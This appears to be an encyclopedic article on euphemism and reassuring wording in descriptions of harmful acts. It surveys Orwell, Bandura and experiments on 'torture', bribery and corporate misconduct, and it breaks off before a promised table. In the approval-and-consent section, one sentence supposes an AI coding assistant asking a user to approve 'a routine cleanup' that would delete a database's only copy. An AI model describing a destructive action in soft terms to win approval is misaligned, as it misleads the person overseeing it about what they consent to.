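# Euphemism and reassuring vocabulary in descriptions of risky or harmful actions

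## What is a euphemism for a harmful act?

A euphemism is a milder or vaguer expression used in place of a direct one for the same thing. "The raid killed forty civilians" is a plain way to report an air raid, while "the raid caused some collateral damage" is a euphemism. "The raid butchered forty innocents" is a dysphemism, the linguists' word for an expression harsher than the neutral one. The direct, ordinary wording that a euphemism replaces is the plain term, which the linguist Kate Burridge calls the orthophemism in *Euphemism and Language Change* (2012). Allan (2012) treats euphemisms, dysphemisms and orthophemisms as kinds of "X-phemism".

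Most euphemisms concern death, sex, illness, old age and other topics that people find awkward. A mourner who hears "passed away", for example, still knows what happened. Euphemisms for harmful or risky acts are a smaller group, and they pose a different problem because somebody often has to decide whether the act goes ahead and may have little besides the words to go on. A minister who reads "some collateral damage" in the plan for a raid, for instance, may permit forty deaths without having thought about them.

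Which words count as soft depends on who is talking to whom, and Burridge doubts that any expression is a euphemism for everybody. But she also thinks it would be silly to deny that people share some sense of which words are soft. Even without context, English speakers will consider "pass away" a gentle way of saying "die", but not "croak".

### Orwell and Bandura

The modern argument about political euphemism owes most to George Orwell, who complained in *Politics and the English Language* (1946) that political writing was largely "the defence of the indefensible". He argued that governments do things, such as the Russian purges and the atomic bombing of Japan, that can be defended only with arguments too brutal for most people to face. Their defenders therefore choose words that name the act without calling up a picture of it. When an army bombards villages from the air, drives out the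 inhabitants and machine-guns the cattle, they call this "pacification". Orwell thought the habit harmed writers too, because ready-made phrases partly hide a writer's meaning even from the writer. He gave examples but no test for identifying a euphemism. Burridge remarks that public opinion is harder to steer than Newspeak, the controlled language of Orwell's later novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would suggest. She grants, however, that his view of euphemism now dominates public discussion.

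In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (1999) includes euphemism in a theory of how ordinary people come to do harm. He argues that people mostly keep to their moral standards because they would condemn themselves if they did not. But this self-condemnation works only when something activates it, and Bandura calls the ways people switch it off "moral disengagement". They can recast the act as acceptable, play down their own part in it, ignore its consequences, or devalue and blame the victims. "Euphemistic labeling" is one way of recasting the act, alongside moral justification and comparison with something worse, and Bandura adds that it reduces the sense of personal responsibility. His passage on it mainly lists phrases. He cites one experiment, by Diener and colleagues (1975), for the claim that people behave more cruelly when an act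 is described in sanitised wording.

Orwell worried about euphemism's effect on a public that might otherwise object, and Bandura about its effect on the person doing the harm. Someone who approves a plan is in both positions, because they are relying on another person's description of an act for which they will be partly responsible.

### Forms of softening

Five forms come up repeatedly. The first three examples below draw on phrases from *"Special needs" is an ineffective euphemism* (Gernsbacher, Raimond and colleagues, 2016), Orwell and Bandura. The other two are made up.

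| Form | Soft wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Milder synonym | The company let 200 people go | The company fired 200 people |
| Abstract noun | Pacification of the district | Bombing villages and driving out the people who live there |
| Technical term | An energetic disassembly | An explosion |
| Sentence with no actor | Forty civilians were killed | Our pilots killed forty civilians |
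| Reassuring adjective | A routine deletion of old records | A deletion of old records |

The grammar of an abstract noun lets a writer leave out who did a harmful act and who suffered it. The verb "bomb" needs a bomber and a target, while "pacification" can be used in a sentence that mentions neither. A sentence that mentions the victims but no actor makes the act appear, as Bandura puts it, to be the work of nameless forces. His most extreme example is a driver who had demolished a telephone pole and told the police that the pole "was approaching".

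Technical terms carry the prestige of Latin and Greek. Burridge calls their use as euphemisms the "blind-them-with-science" school, a name taken from the lexicographer John Ayto. Bandura found an example, "energetic disassembly", in the vocabulary of the nuclear power industry. He also describes how jargon from a respectable activity can make a criminal one sound acceptable, as when people in the Nixon administration called a conspiracy a "game plan".

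Unlike the other kinds, a reassuring adjective adds a claim rather than replacing a word. "Routine" implies that people do this often and that it usually goes well, which may be untrue of the deletion in question. "Surgical", in the phrase "clean, surgical strikes", suggests healing as well as precision. Strictly speaking, such an adjective is closer to what Orwell called question-begging than to euphemism, because it assumes a conclusion that the reader should judge on the evidence.

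Writers also combine these forms. "Some routine collateral effects were observed" has a reassuring adjective, an abstract noun and no actor, so a reader could miss that someone had died.

### Missing facts and changed tone

Soft wording can leave out a fact, so that the reader is unsure which act the writer means or what the act will do. It can also keep the facts and change only the tone, so that the reader knows what the act is but judges it less severe.

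"The raid caused some collateral damage" leaves out whether the raid killed forty people or broke forty windows. "The raid cost forty civilians their lives" is gentler than "the raid killed forty civilians", but it contains the same information. The University of Waterloo's *The truth about doublespeak* gives another pair that differs almost only in tone, "working at a meat-processing plant" and "working at a slaughterhouse". The first phrase is still slightly less informative, because some meat-processing plants only cut and pack meat, without slaughtering animals.

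Asking readers to say in their own words who will do what to whom, and with what result, usually shows whether a euphemism hides a fact or only softens the tone. A reader who cannot answer is missing a fact. If a reader answers correctly but still rates the act as milder than people who read the plain version do, the tone explains the difference. The answer depends on the reader as well as the phrase. A targeting officer may know exactly what "collateral damage" covers in a strike report, while a newspaper reader may have only a vague idea.

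Some definitions of euphemism include a loss of precision. Among those Jing-Schmidt quotes in *Euphemism*, the *Oxford English Dictionary* describes the harsher term as the one that would "more precisely designate what is intended", and another calls euphemisms "conventionally imprecise". By contrast, Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026), in *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*, say that euphemisms soften the evaluation while preserving the core facts, and distinguish them from doublespeak in general on that basis.

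That definition is clear but hard to keep to. The paper's example is "collateral damage" for "wounded civilian", but "collateral damage" could just as easily mean a dead civilian or a damaged house. One of the experimental word pairs is "to lie" and "to conceal", yet a blood donor can conceal his HIV status without lying, by saying nothing. In a check of the materials, 32 people agreed on which expression was softer in 18 of 20 pairs. This shows that the words differed in softness, but not that both words in a pair named the same act. A harsher judgment of the liar might therefore be a response to what he did rather than to the word used.

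Crespo-Fernández, in *Euphemisms and political discourse in the British regional press*, makes a related distinction between euphemism used out of concern for the hearer's feelings and euphemism used to conceal facts. This distinction depends on the speaker's purpose, but a euphemism can obscure facts even when the speaker doesn't intend it to. People who say "special needs" instead of "disability" generally mean it kindly, yet when Gernsbacher and colleagues collected free associations to the two terms, "special needs" raised more unanswered questions.

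The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Anyone who knows a missing fact can add it, but adding facts doesn't fix a problem of tone, and people may disagree about which wording is neutral.

### Lying, omission, vagueness and jargon

Euphemism is easy to confuse with lying and with paltering, which means misleading someone with a truthful statement. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement that one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that the person believe it. An officer who reports civilian deaths as "collateral damage" believes his statement, so he has not lied. If he hoped his readers would imagine broken windows, he has paltered. In the encyclopedia's example of paltering, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino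 that week. She truthfully replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for a fortnight, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before.

Some philosophers reject the traditional definition and count any statement made with intent to deceive as a lie. On their view, the officer's euphemism could be a lie, but "passed away" at a funeral would not be. Ordinary readers seem closer to the traditional view. *Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2022) reports studies in which people judged an act more favourably when "enhanced interrogation" replaced "torture", yet regarded both kinds of description as largely truthful and distinct from lies.

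An omission leaves the act out of the account. Under the traditional definition, nobody can lie by omission, because a lie requires a statement. In practice, omission differs from euphemism because a soft phrase gives the reader something to ask about. The minister can ask what "collateral damage" includes, but he is unlikely to ask about a paragraph that the officer never wrote. The two overlap somewhat, since speakers form some euphemisms by dropping words. Burridge's example is "getting on", short for "getting on in years".

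Vagueness is different from euphemism, and Orwell listed the two separately, along with question-begging. "Something terrible happened in the town" is vague but does not soften what happened. "The vet put the dog to sleep" softens the event without being vague, since adults understand that the dog is dead.

Jargon causes the most trouble, because the same term can be plain for one reader and a euphemism for another. Cardiologists use "myocardial infarction" among themselves as the ordinary name for a heart attack, but a frightened patient who hears it may not realize that she has had one. Not every ponderous term is a euphemism, though. Burridge cites the hamburger trade's "autocondimentation", which means that customers salt their own burgers. The word lends the trade some dignity, but it doesn't hide an unpleasant fact. A technical term is plain for readers who fully understand it, and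 problems begin when the document reaches people who don't, or who wrongly think they do.

### What euphemism is good for

People have decent reasons for softening their words, and often it harms no one. A nurse who tells a widow that her husband "passed away" hides nothing from her. An employer who announces that an employee is absent "for health reasons" leaves out a fact that the rest of the staff have no right to know.

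Softer wording can also avoid prejudging a question. Police who say "the shooting" rather than "the murder" before a trial leave the verdict to the court. The harsh version of the air raid report does prejudge, because "butchered" implies an intention that the pilots may not have had. A dysphemism like this can mislead readers as much as a euphemism can.

Crespo-Fernández found that British regional politicians used euphemisms to conceal, but also to show sensitivity to their audience, criticise politely and avoid marginalising disadvantaged groups. Burridge, who once worked in a geriatric hospital, says the staff's irreverent slang made the work easier to bear. Gernsbacher and colleagues cite a suggestion in the research literature that euphemisms let people think about matters they would otherwise avoid.

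A well-meant euphemism can make people view the person it describes more negatively. Gernsbacher and colleagues asked 530 adults to rank imaginary people, for instance as possible roommates, and changed only a word or two in one of the descriptions. Participants viewed a person described as having "special needs" more negatively than one described as having "a disability" or a specific disability such as blindness. The article also cites laboratory work in which people used euphemisms more to save their own face than their listener's.

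### Approval and consent

When a harmful act needs someone's approval, the agent is the person, organisation or AI system that proposes the act or carries it out. The principal is the person or body the agent acts for and seeks approval from. The plan description is the text the principal reads before deciding, and approval is the principal's recorded yes to that text. Consent is agreement to the act itself, given with an adequate understanding of what it is and does.

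Suppose an air staff asks a minister to approve "a strike on the command post with limited collateral damage", where the collateral damage is the death of forty civilians, and the minister signs. Whether the minister has also consented to killing those civilians depends on what the minister understood, and how much understanding is enough is a long-standing question in law and ethics. The same problem can arise on a much smaller scale when an AI coding assistant asks its user to approve "a routine cleanup" that would delete the only copy of a database.

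If the minister thought "collateral damage" meant damaged buildings, he agreed to a different act from the one that followed. If he knew how many deaths to expect and the phrase only led him to give them less weight, he knew what he was agreeing to, and it is much harder to say that his consent was defective.

A principal may also prefer not to understand. Bandura describes authorities who deliberately stay uninformed and don't ask the obvious questions. He quotes an American secretary of state who told a presidential adviser in the Iran-Contra affair, "Just tell me what I need to know." In such a case, the soft wording suits the person who signs the document at least as well as the person who drafted it, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone which of them wanted the fact left out.

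## Does softer wording make people judge a harmful act less harshly?

Usually it does. Since Bandura wrote about sanitised wording, psychologists have tested the related claim that soft wording makes people more lenient about a harmful act committed by somebody else. Most of their experiments randomly assign participants to read about an act in soft words or in plain or harsh ones, so if one group is more lenient on average, the wording is the likely reason. Readers of the soft version have been more lenient in most of these comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin and sometimes by very little.

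### Swapping one term for another

Walker and colleagues ran four studies with 1,906 US residents, published in *Cognition* in 2021. Participants read short statements about what someone had done, each containing either an agreeable term or a disagreeable one with a related meaning, such as "enhanced interrogation" or "torture". *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) lists "neutralizing" and "killing" as another pair.

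In the first two studies, participants rated how much they agreed with the action and how true and how deceptive the statement was, and said whether it was, strictly speaking, a lie. They agreed more with an action when the statement contained the agreeable term, but didn't consider either version a lie. This suggests that readers may not notice or question a slanted description. For example, someone who finds nothing false in "the unit neutralised three guards" has no obvious reason to ask whether the guards are dead.

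However, these comparisons are between agreeable terms and disagreeable ones, which Walker and colleagues call dysphemistic, with no neutral term in between. If readers of "enhanced interrogation" approve more than readers of "torture" do, the soft term may have raised approval, the harsh term may have lowered it, or both.

In some of the pairs, the two wordings can also describe different acts. "Neutralizing" a guard could mean tying him up without killing him. Participants who were more comfortable with that word may have pictured a guard who was still alive. If so, they didn't know the act was a killing, and they may have been no more tolerant of killing than anyone else.

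### What readers think of the speaker

In the third study, participants rated the trustworthiness and moral character of the person who had made the statement, and how much criticism that person deserved. They thought a speaker who had described a well-known action was considerably more moral and trustworthy than a liar, whether the speaker had used agreeable or disagreeable terms.

Walker (2023), in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, a doctoral dissertation covering eight experiments with 4,828 participants, claims only that a careful speaker avoids most of the reputational damage of lying. It is easy to seem more trustworthy than a liar, so the result doesn't show whether readers trust a euphemistic speaker as much as a plain-spoken one.

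Even so, that gives an agent a reason to prefer euphemisms to lies. Suppose an official wants his minister to approve a killing and expects the minister to learn the details eventually. If the minister reacts as the participants did, the official will lose less of the minister's trust by writing "neutralise" than by writing that nobody would be hurt.

Walker also compared loaded wording with neutral wording, using politically contentious events. For example, a neutral speaker said that a policy would "relax voter ID requirements and expand mail-in voting", while the liberal wording was "expand voting rights" and the conservative wording was "reduce election security". Democrats and Republicans both judged speakers who used their own side's wording to be more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than the neutral speaker, and speakers who used the other side's wording to be less so. *Partisan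 language in a polarized world* (Walker, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two experiments on such language with 1,121 participants.

Favourable wording can earn a speaker extra trust, at least from people who already sympathise with what the speaker is describing. A minister who badly wants a military operation to go ahead may be one of them. The partisan wording also pushed Democrats and Republicans further apart in their opinions of the events described and made those opinions more extreme. But "expand voting rights" names a benefit and "reduce election security" names a cost, so the phrases differ in substance as well as tone.

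### Adding facts and translating back

In the fourth study, Walker and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with an action after reading a statement about it, either alone or with factual information about the events. The agreeable terms had less influence on the people who knew more, but they still had some, which suggests that soft wording doesn't work only by leaving readers unsure of what happened. PsyPost reported a similar result from the experiments on partisan wording, in which extra details reduced the polarising effect of the words but didn't remove it.

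Walker advises people to learn the details of an event if they don't want a friend, politician or journalist to sway them. His results suggest that this helps but won't protect anyone completely.

Stanley and Neck (2025) ran experiments on bribery and fraud with 3,081 participants in total, published in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* as *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments*. Participants who read a euphemistic label for the offence thought it less serious than those who read the plain label. They were also less keen to see the offender punished, which Stanley and Neck attribute to the lower perceived seriousness.

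Telling participants afterwards what the euphemism stood for brought their judgments of severity and punishment closer to those of people who had read the plain label from the start, but a gap remained.

The remaining gap is hard to explain by a missing fact, because a reader who knows that a "facilitating payment" was a bribe has little left to misunderstand. A change of tone is a more natural explanation. It is consistent with brain recordings by Gorodnicheva and colleagues, who found a weaker late response to euphemisms than to plain words for violations of social norms.

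But some participants may simply have skimmed the translation, or formed an opinion before they reached it and not revised it. The fourth study added facts, but no set of facts is complete, so readers could still imagine a gentler version of whatever was left out.

Stanley and Neck conclude that participants did not adjust their judgments enough. This assumes that people who read the plain label judged correctly, but a difference between two groups cannot by itself show which group is mistaken. The assumption seems reasonable for bribery, because "bribe" is the ordinary name for the offence. It would be less reasonable if the comparison were with a dysphemism. For example, someone who reads that pilots "butchered" forty people and then learns that the pilots were aiming at a command post should become more lenient.

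### How large is the difference?

Farrow, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2021), in *‘Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool’*, measured how softer wording affects judgments of corporate behaviour. They recruited 680 people through Foule Factory, a French platform that pays people for small online tasks. Half of them read descriptions of six harmful or questionable things that companies had done, with 170 people reading plain descriptions and 170 reading soft ones.

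Participants rated each company's action from 1 ("very unethical") to 7 ("very ethical") and said whether they would sign a petition against it. The table shows the average ratings and the share who said they would sign.

| Plain wording | Soft wording | Rating, plain | Rating, soft | Would sign, plain | Would sign, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polluted the river | Discharged effluents in the river | 1.18 | 1.08 | 84% | 84% |
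| Spread sewage sludge on farmland | Spread biosolids on farmland | 2.35 | 3.18 | 48% | 35% |
| Fired several employees | Invited several collaborators to continue their career in more promising sectors | 3.52 | 4.71 | 11% | 6% |
| Paid officials a €200,000 bribe | Paid officials a €200,000 soft commission | 1.56 | 2.00 | 53% | 50% |
| Signed with a supplier that employs young children | Signed with a supplier who hires young employees under the legal working age | 1.18 | 1.76 | 80% | 65% |
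| Used moral harassment to make employees resign without compensation | Had to increase "professional constraints", which led employees to a voluntary termination | 1.11 | 3.00 | 81% | 28% |

The soft version received the milder rating in five of the six scenarios. The average rating across all six was 1.8 for the plain versions and 2.6 for the soft ones. Most of the acts still looked bad in soft words. The rating for signing with the supplier that used child labour, for instance, rose only from 1.18 to 1.76, still close to the bottom of the scale. Only the layoffs crossed the midpoint, moving on average from slightly unethical when the company "fired" employees to slightly ethical when it "invited" them to more promising sectors.

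The largest difference comes from the pair with the least similar facts, which is about "moral harassment", the French expression for bullying at work. In the plain version, the company bullies people so that they will resign and it can avoid paying them compensation. The soft version omits the purpose and the money, adds that the company "had to" act, and calls the departures voluntary. A reader could easily take it to mean that work became harder and some people chose to leave. Without this scenario, the average difference in ratings falls from 0.8 to about 0.6 of a point.

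Other pairs have a milder form of the same problem. A supplier who hires "young employees under the legal working age" might employ fifteen-year-olds, whereas "young children" suggests something much worse. "Biosolids" refers to the same material as "sewage sludge", but a reader who is new to the word may not know that. Farrow and colleagues accept that a euphemism and its plain term often overlap only partly in meaning. They say they chose pairs with substantial overlap, but the harassment pair doesn't fit that description very well.

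The bribery pair comes closest to a pure change of tone. Both versions state that, to get a €5 million contract, the company paid €200,000 to the officials in charge of awarding it. Only the name of the payment differs. Calling it a "soft commission" raised the average rating by 0.44 points on a 1-to-7 scale. That is a real difference, but it is less than a quarter of the difference in the harassment scenario.

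In the river pollution case, by contrast, people judged a company that "discharged effluents" slightly more harshly than one that "polluted" the river. The difference was only a tenth of a point, and it became statistically weaker when the researchers accounted for participants' age, income, ethical outlook and similar characteristics. People rated both versions so close to the worst possible score that slightly harsher or milder wording could make little difference. One possible reason for the reversal is that "discharged" sounds deliberate, while a company can pollute a river by accident.

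Softer wording affected people's willingness to sign petitions less than it affected their ratings. The drop in willingness to sign was clear for sewage sludge, child labour and harassment. For bribery, the wording changed the ratings, but willingness to sign fell by only three percentage points, which could easily be chance. For the layoffs, few people were willing to sign even without the softer wording, and the drop from 11% to 6% became statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

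Participants mostly leaned towards thinking companies hypocritical, but the more suspicious ones were not noticeably harder to influence with soft wording in any of the six scenarios. Farrow and colleagues had expected soft wording to fail with such people. The result may not apply to how people read a company's own statements, because the scenarios described the companies from outside. Participants who distrusted companies had no particular reason to distrust these descriptions, but they might have read the same words more warily in a company press release.

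The other 340 participants read about praiseworthy acts, in either plain or more flattering words. The flattering versions generally earned higher ratings, but they are not euphemisms in the usual sense. One plain version described a company that "did not pay" a bribe. The flattering version added a sacrifice, because the company "preferred to give up" a very advantageous contract by refusing to pay. In the economic and social scenarios, but not the two environmental ones, wording affected judgments of harmful acts more than judgments of praiseworthy ones. The researchers had also predicted that euphemisms would have the strongest effect in economic scenarios, then social and then environmental ones, but they found no clear order.

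A French result is useful because most earlier studies had relied on English speakers. Farrow and colleagues present theirs partly as a check on a survey by Rittenburg, Gladney and Stephenson (2016), whose participants were more likely to rate a business practice as appropriate when they read a euphemistic description of it.

But the effect sizes in the table are probably not typical of euphemisms. The researchers tested their wording on students, colleagues and acquaintances, and settled on it when these people found the plain versions much more neutral than the soft ones. This selects pairs with a noticeable contrast. The phrases a company or an army uses every day may be subtler, and these six scenarios don't show whether that makes them weaker or harder to notice.

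### The word "torture"

Researchers have tested "torture" and "enhanced interrogation" more often than most pairs of terms, partly because the Bush administration used the milder phrase for the CIA's treatment of terrorism suspects. Ohio University's *Language matters when discussing support of interrogation techniques* describes five experiments on this wording by the psychologists Kimberly Rios and Dominik Mischkowski, with a total of 3,179 participants.

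In the first experiment, 293 people read an article about the treatment of terrorism suspects. The headline was either "Torture of Terrorism Suspects" or "Enhanced Interrogation of Terrorism Suspects", but the description of the practices was the same. Participants then answered five questions about their attitude to the practices, and the questions used the same label as the headline. Finally, the researchers asked participants whether they would like to sign a petition to make the practices less severe.

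The second and third experiments, with 297 and 316 people, added questions about how severe the practices were and how distressed the participants felt. The fourth used a nationally representative sample of 1,050.

People who read "torture" supported the practices less and thought them more severe. They also felt more distress and more empathy with the detainee, and were more willing to sign. Both liberals and conservatives reacted this way. The first three experiments took place in 2014, when the subject was in the news, in the weeks after a Senate committee published its report on the CIA's practices. The last two, two years later, had the same outcome, so the effect did not depend on the news coverage.

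These experiments are better evidence than the French ones of a change in tone, because all the participants read the same description of what interrogators did to the suspects. Adding facts to a soft label evidently doesn't cancel its effect, as Walker and colleagues also found.

The fifth experiment is the most informative because it tested more than two labels. Its 1,223 participants read about "torture", "enhanced interrogation", "interrogation" or "harsh interrogation". They reacted similarly to the last three but judged "torture" more harshly. Adding "enhanced" to "interrogation" made little difference, and even "harsh", which is not a reassuring word, did not bring reactions close to those for "torture". People seem to have been more lenient mainly because the word "torture" was absent, rather than because "enhanced" sounded soothing.

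Readers are about equally tolerant of "interrogation" and "enhanced interrogation," but a reviewer checking a plan for suspiciously gentle phrases would stop at "enhanced interrogation" and might let "interrogation" pass. A writer can soften a description just by choosing a broad, neutral word that covers the harmful act along with many harmless ones. "Interrogation," for example, also covers routine police questioning in which no one is hurt.

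However, "torture" is an unusual word, and other plain terms may not have the same effect. It names a crime as well as a practice, and most people know they are supposed to oppose it. Someone who accepts interrogators slapping a prisoner might still refuse to tell a researcher that he supports torture.

The questions repeated the label from the headline, which makes this harder to sort out. People asked about "torture" may have been giving their opinion of torture in general, while people asked about "enhanced interrogation" may have been thinking mainly of the practices in the article. The same applies to the petition. A researcher could separate opinions of the practices from opinions of torture in general by changing the label only in the headline and asking everyone about "the practices described above".

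Factors other than the label also affect opinion on torture. After the Senate report came out in December 2014, several polls appeared to show that most Americans supported the CIA programme. *Are Americans really okay with torture?* reports a survey experiment by researchers who doubted this. They varied how they asked the question, for instance by mentioning the attacks of 11 September 2001, linking the policy to the Bush administration, naming the specific tactics or pointing out the consequences for American interests abroad. The results ranged from slim support to substantial opposition, depending on which of these considerations people had in mind.

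Most of these variations add a new consideration and are not euphemisms. Naming the tactics is the closest to a plain description, since it replaces a general label with specific acts. The experiment makes it difficult to treat any single poll as the public's true view and soft wording as a distortion of it. Opinion may have been so loosely held that almost any change in the question would have moved it.

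### Readers with nothing to approve

Participants in these experiments judged acts for which other people were responsible, mostly online and from a few sentences or a short article. For example, a woman in the French study who rated the soft commission 2 instead of 1 had not sent money to any official and would not be blamed for misreading the phrase.

Walker told Kara-Yakoubian that the conditions of his studies were "somewhat artificial". The people and events were fictional, and the statements came from an unknown speaker, so participants could not take the speaker's interests and biases into account. By contrast, a minister who reads a plan from his air staff knows who wrote it and that they want him to approve it.

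Being responsible for a decision could either weaken or strengthen the effect of soft wording. A minister who expects an inquiry if a raid goes wrong has good reason to ask what "limited collateral damage" means, but he may be one of those decision-makers who would rather not know. A study participant paid a small sum to rate six scenarios has neither motive, so her ratings can't show which motive would be stronger.

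Another difference is that Stanley and Neck asked about punishment for offences that had already happened, whereas a principal reads about an act that has not happened yet. He can refuse, ask for changes or question the person who wrote the plan. If he has read hundreds of similar plans, he may know what the usual phrases mean, but he may also be so used to them that he no longer thinks about the people they refer to.

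The closest these participants came to making a decision was saying whether they would sign a petition, which would have required almost nothing of them. In the bribery scenario, people who read the softer wording rated the act as less unethical but were about as willing to sign as everyone else, so a milder opinion of an act doesn't always lead to a different choice. Farrow and colleagues suggest a stricter test, in which participants would earn less money if a euphemism misled them.

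## Why does softer wording work, and when does it fail?

Suppose a company has paid an official to award it a contract, and its report calls the payment a "commission". Readers may judge the payment leniently because they imagine an ordinary fee. Or they may know what the money was for but feel less disgust than "bribe" would have caused. They may also never ask whether the payment was wrong, because "commission" doesn't prompt them to.

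These explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different things.

| Why readers are lenient | What should happen once they know the facts | When the soft phrase should backfire |
|---|---|---|
| They imagine a milder act | The leniency disappears | The phrase makes them imagine something worse |
| The words upset them less | The leniency remains | The phrase has itself become upsetting |
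| The words don't mark the act as wrong | The leniency remains until somebody raises the question of wrongdoing | Readers notice that the writer is avoiding the usual word |

### Imagining a milder act

The psychologist Steven Pinker dismisses euphemism as a form of lying, according to *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity* (Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce, 2011). His example is "revenue enhancement", which could mean many things besides taxes. He argues that listeners assume a politician who meant taxes would have said "taxes", so they think of something else. He adds that people easily understand the deception once somebody points it out.

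In a review of research on linguistic framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) argue that a description shapes the reader's mental model of a situation, and that a slight change in wording can alter that model. For example, a voter who doesn't picture a tax rise when reading "revenue enhancement" won't see one to object to.

Softer wording probably leads some readers to imagine a milder act, especially when the phrase is very vague. But in the experiments by Walker and colleagues and in *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments*, giving readers the facts reduced their leniency without removing it, so something else must be affecting the readers who know what happened.

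### Words that upset people less

Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce think that the sound of a harsh word can cause an unpleasant feeling directly, without the listener having to think about its meaning. They compare this to the way a rat learns to react to a bell. If they are right, a euphemism could mean exactly the same as the plain term and still upset people less because it sounds different.

They tested this on 24 volunteers, who read words aloud while electrodes on their fingers measured changes in the skin's electrical resistance, a common measure of emotional arousal. The words included the two the researchers considered most offensive in English and their euphemisms, "F-word" and "C-word". For comparison, the volunteers also read "glue" and "drum" and the made-up euphemisms "G-word" and "D-word".

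The researchers explained beforehand what each euphemism stood for. After reading each item, the volunteers said whether it referred to a swear word, and nobody made a mistake. Even so, the swear words produced larger skin responses than their euphemisms. "Glue" and "drum" produced about the same response as "G-word" and "D-word", so replacing a word doesn't calm people unless the original word was upsetting.

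One objection is that people who say "F-word" instead of the swear word show that they don't want to offend, and the volunteers may have responded to that difference rather than to the sound. Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce doubt this because the volunteers were only reading aloud from a screen. They also mention that some listeners took offence when a BBC presenter accidentally swore while saying the name of the politician Jeremy Hunt, although it was obviously a slip of the tongue. But they admit they can't rule out that differences in meaning or intention fully explain their result.

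Research on people's first and second languages gives their view some support. They cite an experiment by Harris and colleagues (2003) in which Turkish speakers had stronger skin responses to taboo words in Turkish than in English, although they knew the words in both languages. In *Social acquisition context matters*, speakers of American English with little exposure to British English had heightened brain responses to American taboo words but not British ones. People seem to need to grow up with a word for it to upset them in this way.

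It is less clear how much this applies to harmful acts. *EEG Based Decoding of the Perception and Regulation of Taboo Words* treats taboo words as a separate class because they are socially inappropriate as well as unpleasant. "Killed" and "bribed" are unpleasant but socially acceptable enough for a newsreader to say on air. Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce presume that if euphemisms can soften the effect of the strongest words in the language, they can do the same for milder ones. But their volunteers didn't read about a harmful act or judge one.

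The closest example is an anecdote from the journalist John Pilger, who asked a salesman at a Paris arms fair how a cluster grenade worked. The salesman said it filled "the objective" with fine particles of copper. Pilger asked whether the objective meant people, and the salesman replied, "Well, er…. If you like." He and his customers could hardly have doubted what a grenade is for, so if the soft wording did anything for them, it made the conversation more comfortable.

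### Leaving the wrong unnamed

Some plain terms, such as "lie", "bribe" and "torture", describe an act and also imply that it is wrong. Softer terms such as "conceal", "commission" and "interrogation" leave the reader to decide whether anyone did wrong, and a reader in a hurry may not do so. This is close to Bandura's idea that people condemn their own conduct only when something prompts them to.

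The experiments on the word "torture" fit this explanation better than the emotional one. Readers were about as tolerant of "harsh interrogation" as of the more pleasant "enhanced interrogation", and neither phrase describes the interrogators' actions as forbidden.

In a September 2026 study, Gorodnicheva and colleagues looked for signs of this process in the brain. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 38 people reading 40 very short stories in Russian. Each story had plain, soft and harmless versions, which differed only in a critical word, such as "lie" or "conceal". Everyone read all 120 texts, one word at a time, and rated how serious the violation was from 0 to 5. The average rating was 4.09 for the plain versions, 3.61 for the soft ones and 0.74 for the harmless ones.

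The researchers measured two brain responses. The N400 is a negative swing in the brain's electrical signal about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, and it is larger when the word doesn't fit what came before, as in "I like my coffee with nails". The P600 is a later, positive swing that researchers associate with fitting a word into the meaning of the whole passage, or with revising a first interpretation. Plain and soft words produced no reliable difference in the N400, but plain words produced a larger P600.

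Gorodnicheva and colleagues conclude that a euphemism reduces the effort readers put into evaluating the act after reading the word, without changing how they first take the word in. To check whether the plain words were simply more upsetting, they controlled statistically for how unpleasant and arousing the words were, and for their length and frequency. The difference in the P600 remained, and the difference between the average ratings fell only from 0.48 to about 0.43 points. People rated stories with more unpleasant words somewhat more harshly, but this explained little of the difference between the plain and soft versions.

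That is good evidence against explaining the effect by emotion alone. It doesn't show whether readers failed to think of the act as wrong or imagined a milder act. Someone who takes "conceal" to mean keeping quiet also has less to evaluate than someone who reads "lie". Gorodnicheva and colleagues did not measure how much the words in each pair differed in meaning, and they accept that soft words allow more ambiguous interpretations as well as less condemning ones.

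The harmless stories produced a larger P600 than the soft versions did, which is a problem for the researchers' account. If the P600 measured how much wrongdoing readers had to evaluate, the harmless stories should have produced the smallest response. The researchers suggest that these stories stood out because two-thirds of the texts described violations. They may be right, but testing this would require another experiment with more harmless stories.

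The study as a whole also calls for caution. The researchers did not preregister it, so they had not publicly committed to an analysis plan in advance. They removed outliers separately for each comparison, and the main comparison of average P600 responses used 34 of the 38 participants. Because everyone read every version of every story, some participants may have noticed the contrast between "lie" and "conceal" and adjusted their ratings to match.

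The ratings also don't show how much milder the soft versions seemed in absolute terms. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse* argues that answers on a labelled scale mean something only relative to each other, just as a dog can be big for a pet but small for a mammal. The averages of 3.61 and 4.09 show that people thought concealing was less serious than lying, but not whether anyone would have excused the concealer.

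Readers of the soft versions apparently still saw a violation. Before the main study, 50 other people rated all the plain and soft versions from 1 ("appropriate") to 3 ("strongly inappropriate"). The plain versions averaged 2.14 and the soft ones 2.01. Only three of the 40 soft versions scored below 1.5, so these raters recognised almost all the acts as at least slightly wrong.

The researchers asked participants whether the behaviour was inappropriate. A manager who reads "we concealed the defect from the buyer" halfway through a progress report gets no such prompt. The milder ratings suggest that soft wording makes a violation seem less serious even to people who are looking for one, but they don't show how many people would overlook the violation if nobody asked.

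The lack of a condemning word can't fully explain why softer wording works either. In the experiment by Farrow and colleagues, flattering words also improved people's opinions of good deeds, which involved no wrongdoing to condemn. However, some of the flattering versions also added facts.

### When a euphemism backfires

"Special needs" is the best-documented failure of softer wording. The table shows how often participants in the experiment by Gernsbacher and colleagues ranked a person last out of four, depending on the label in that person's description.

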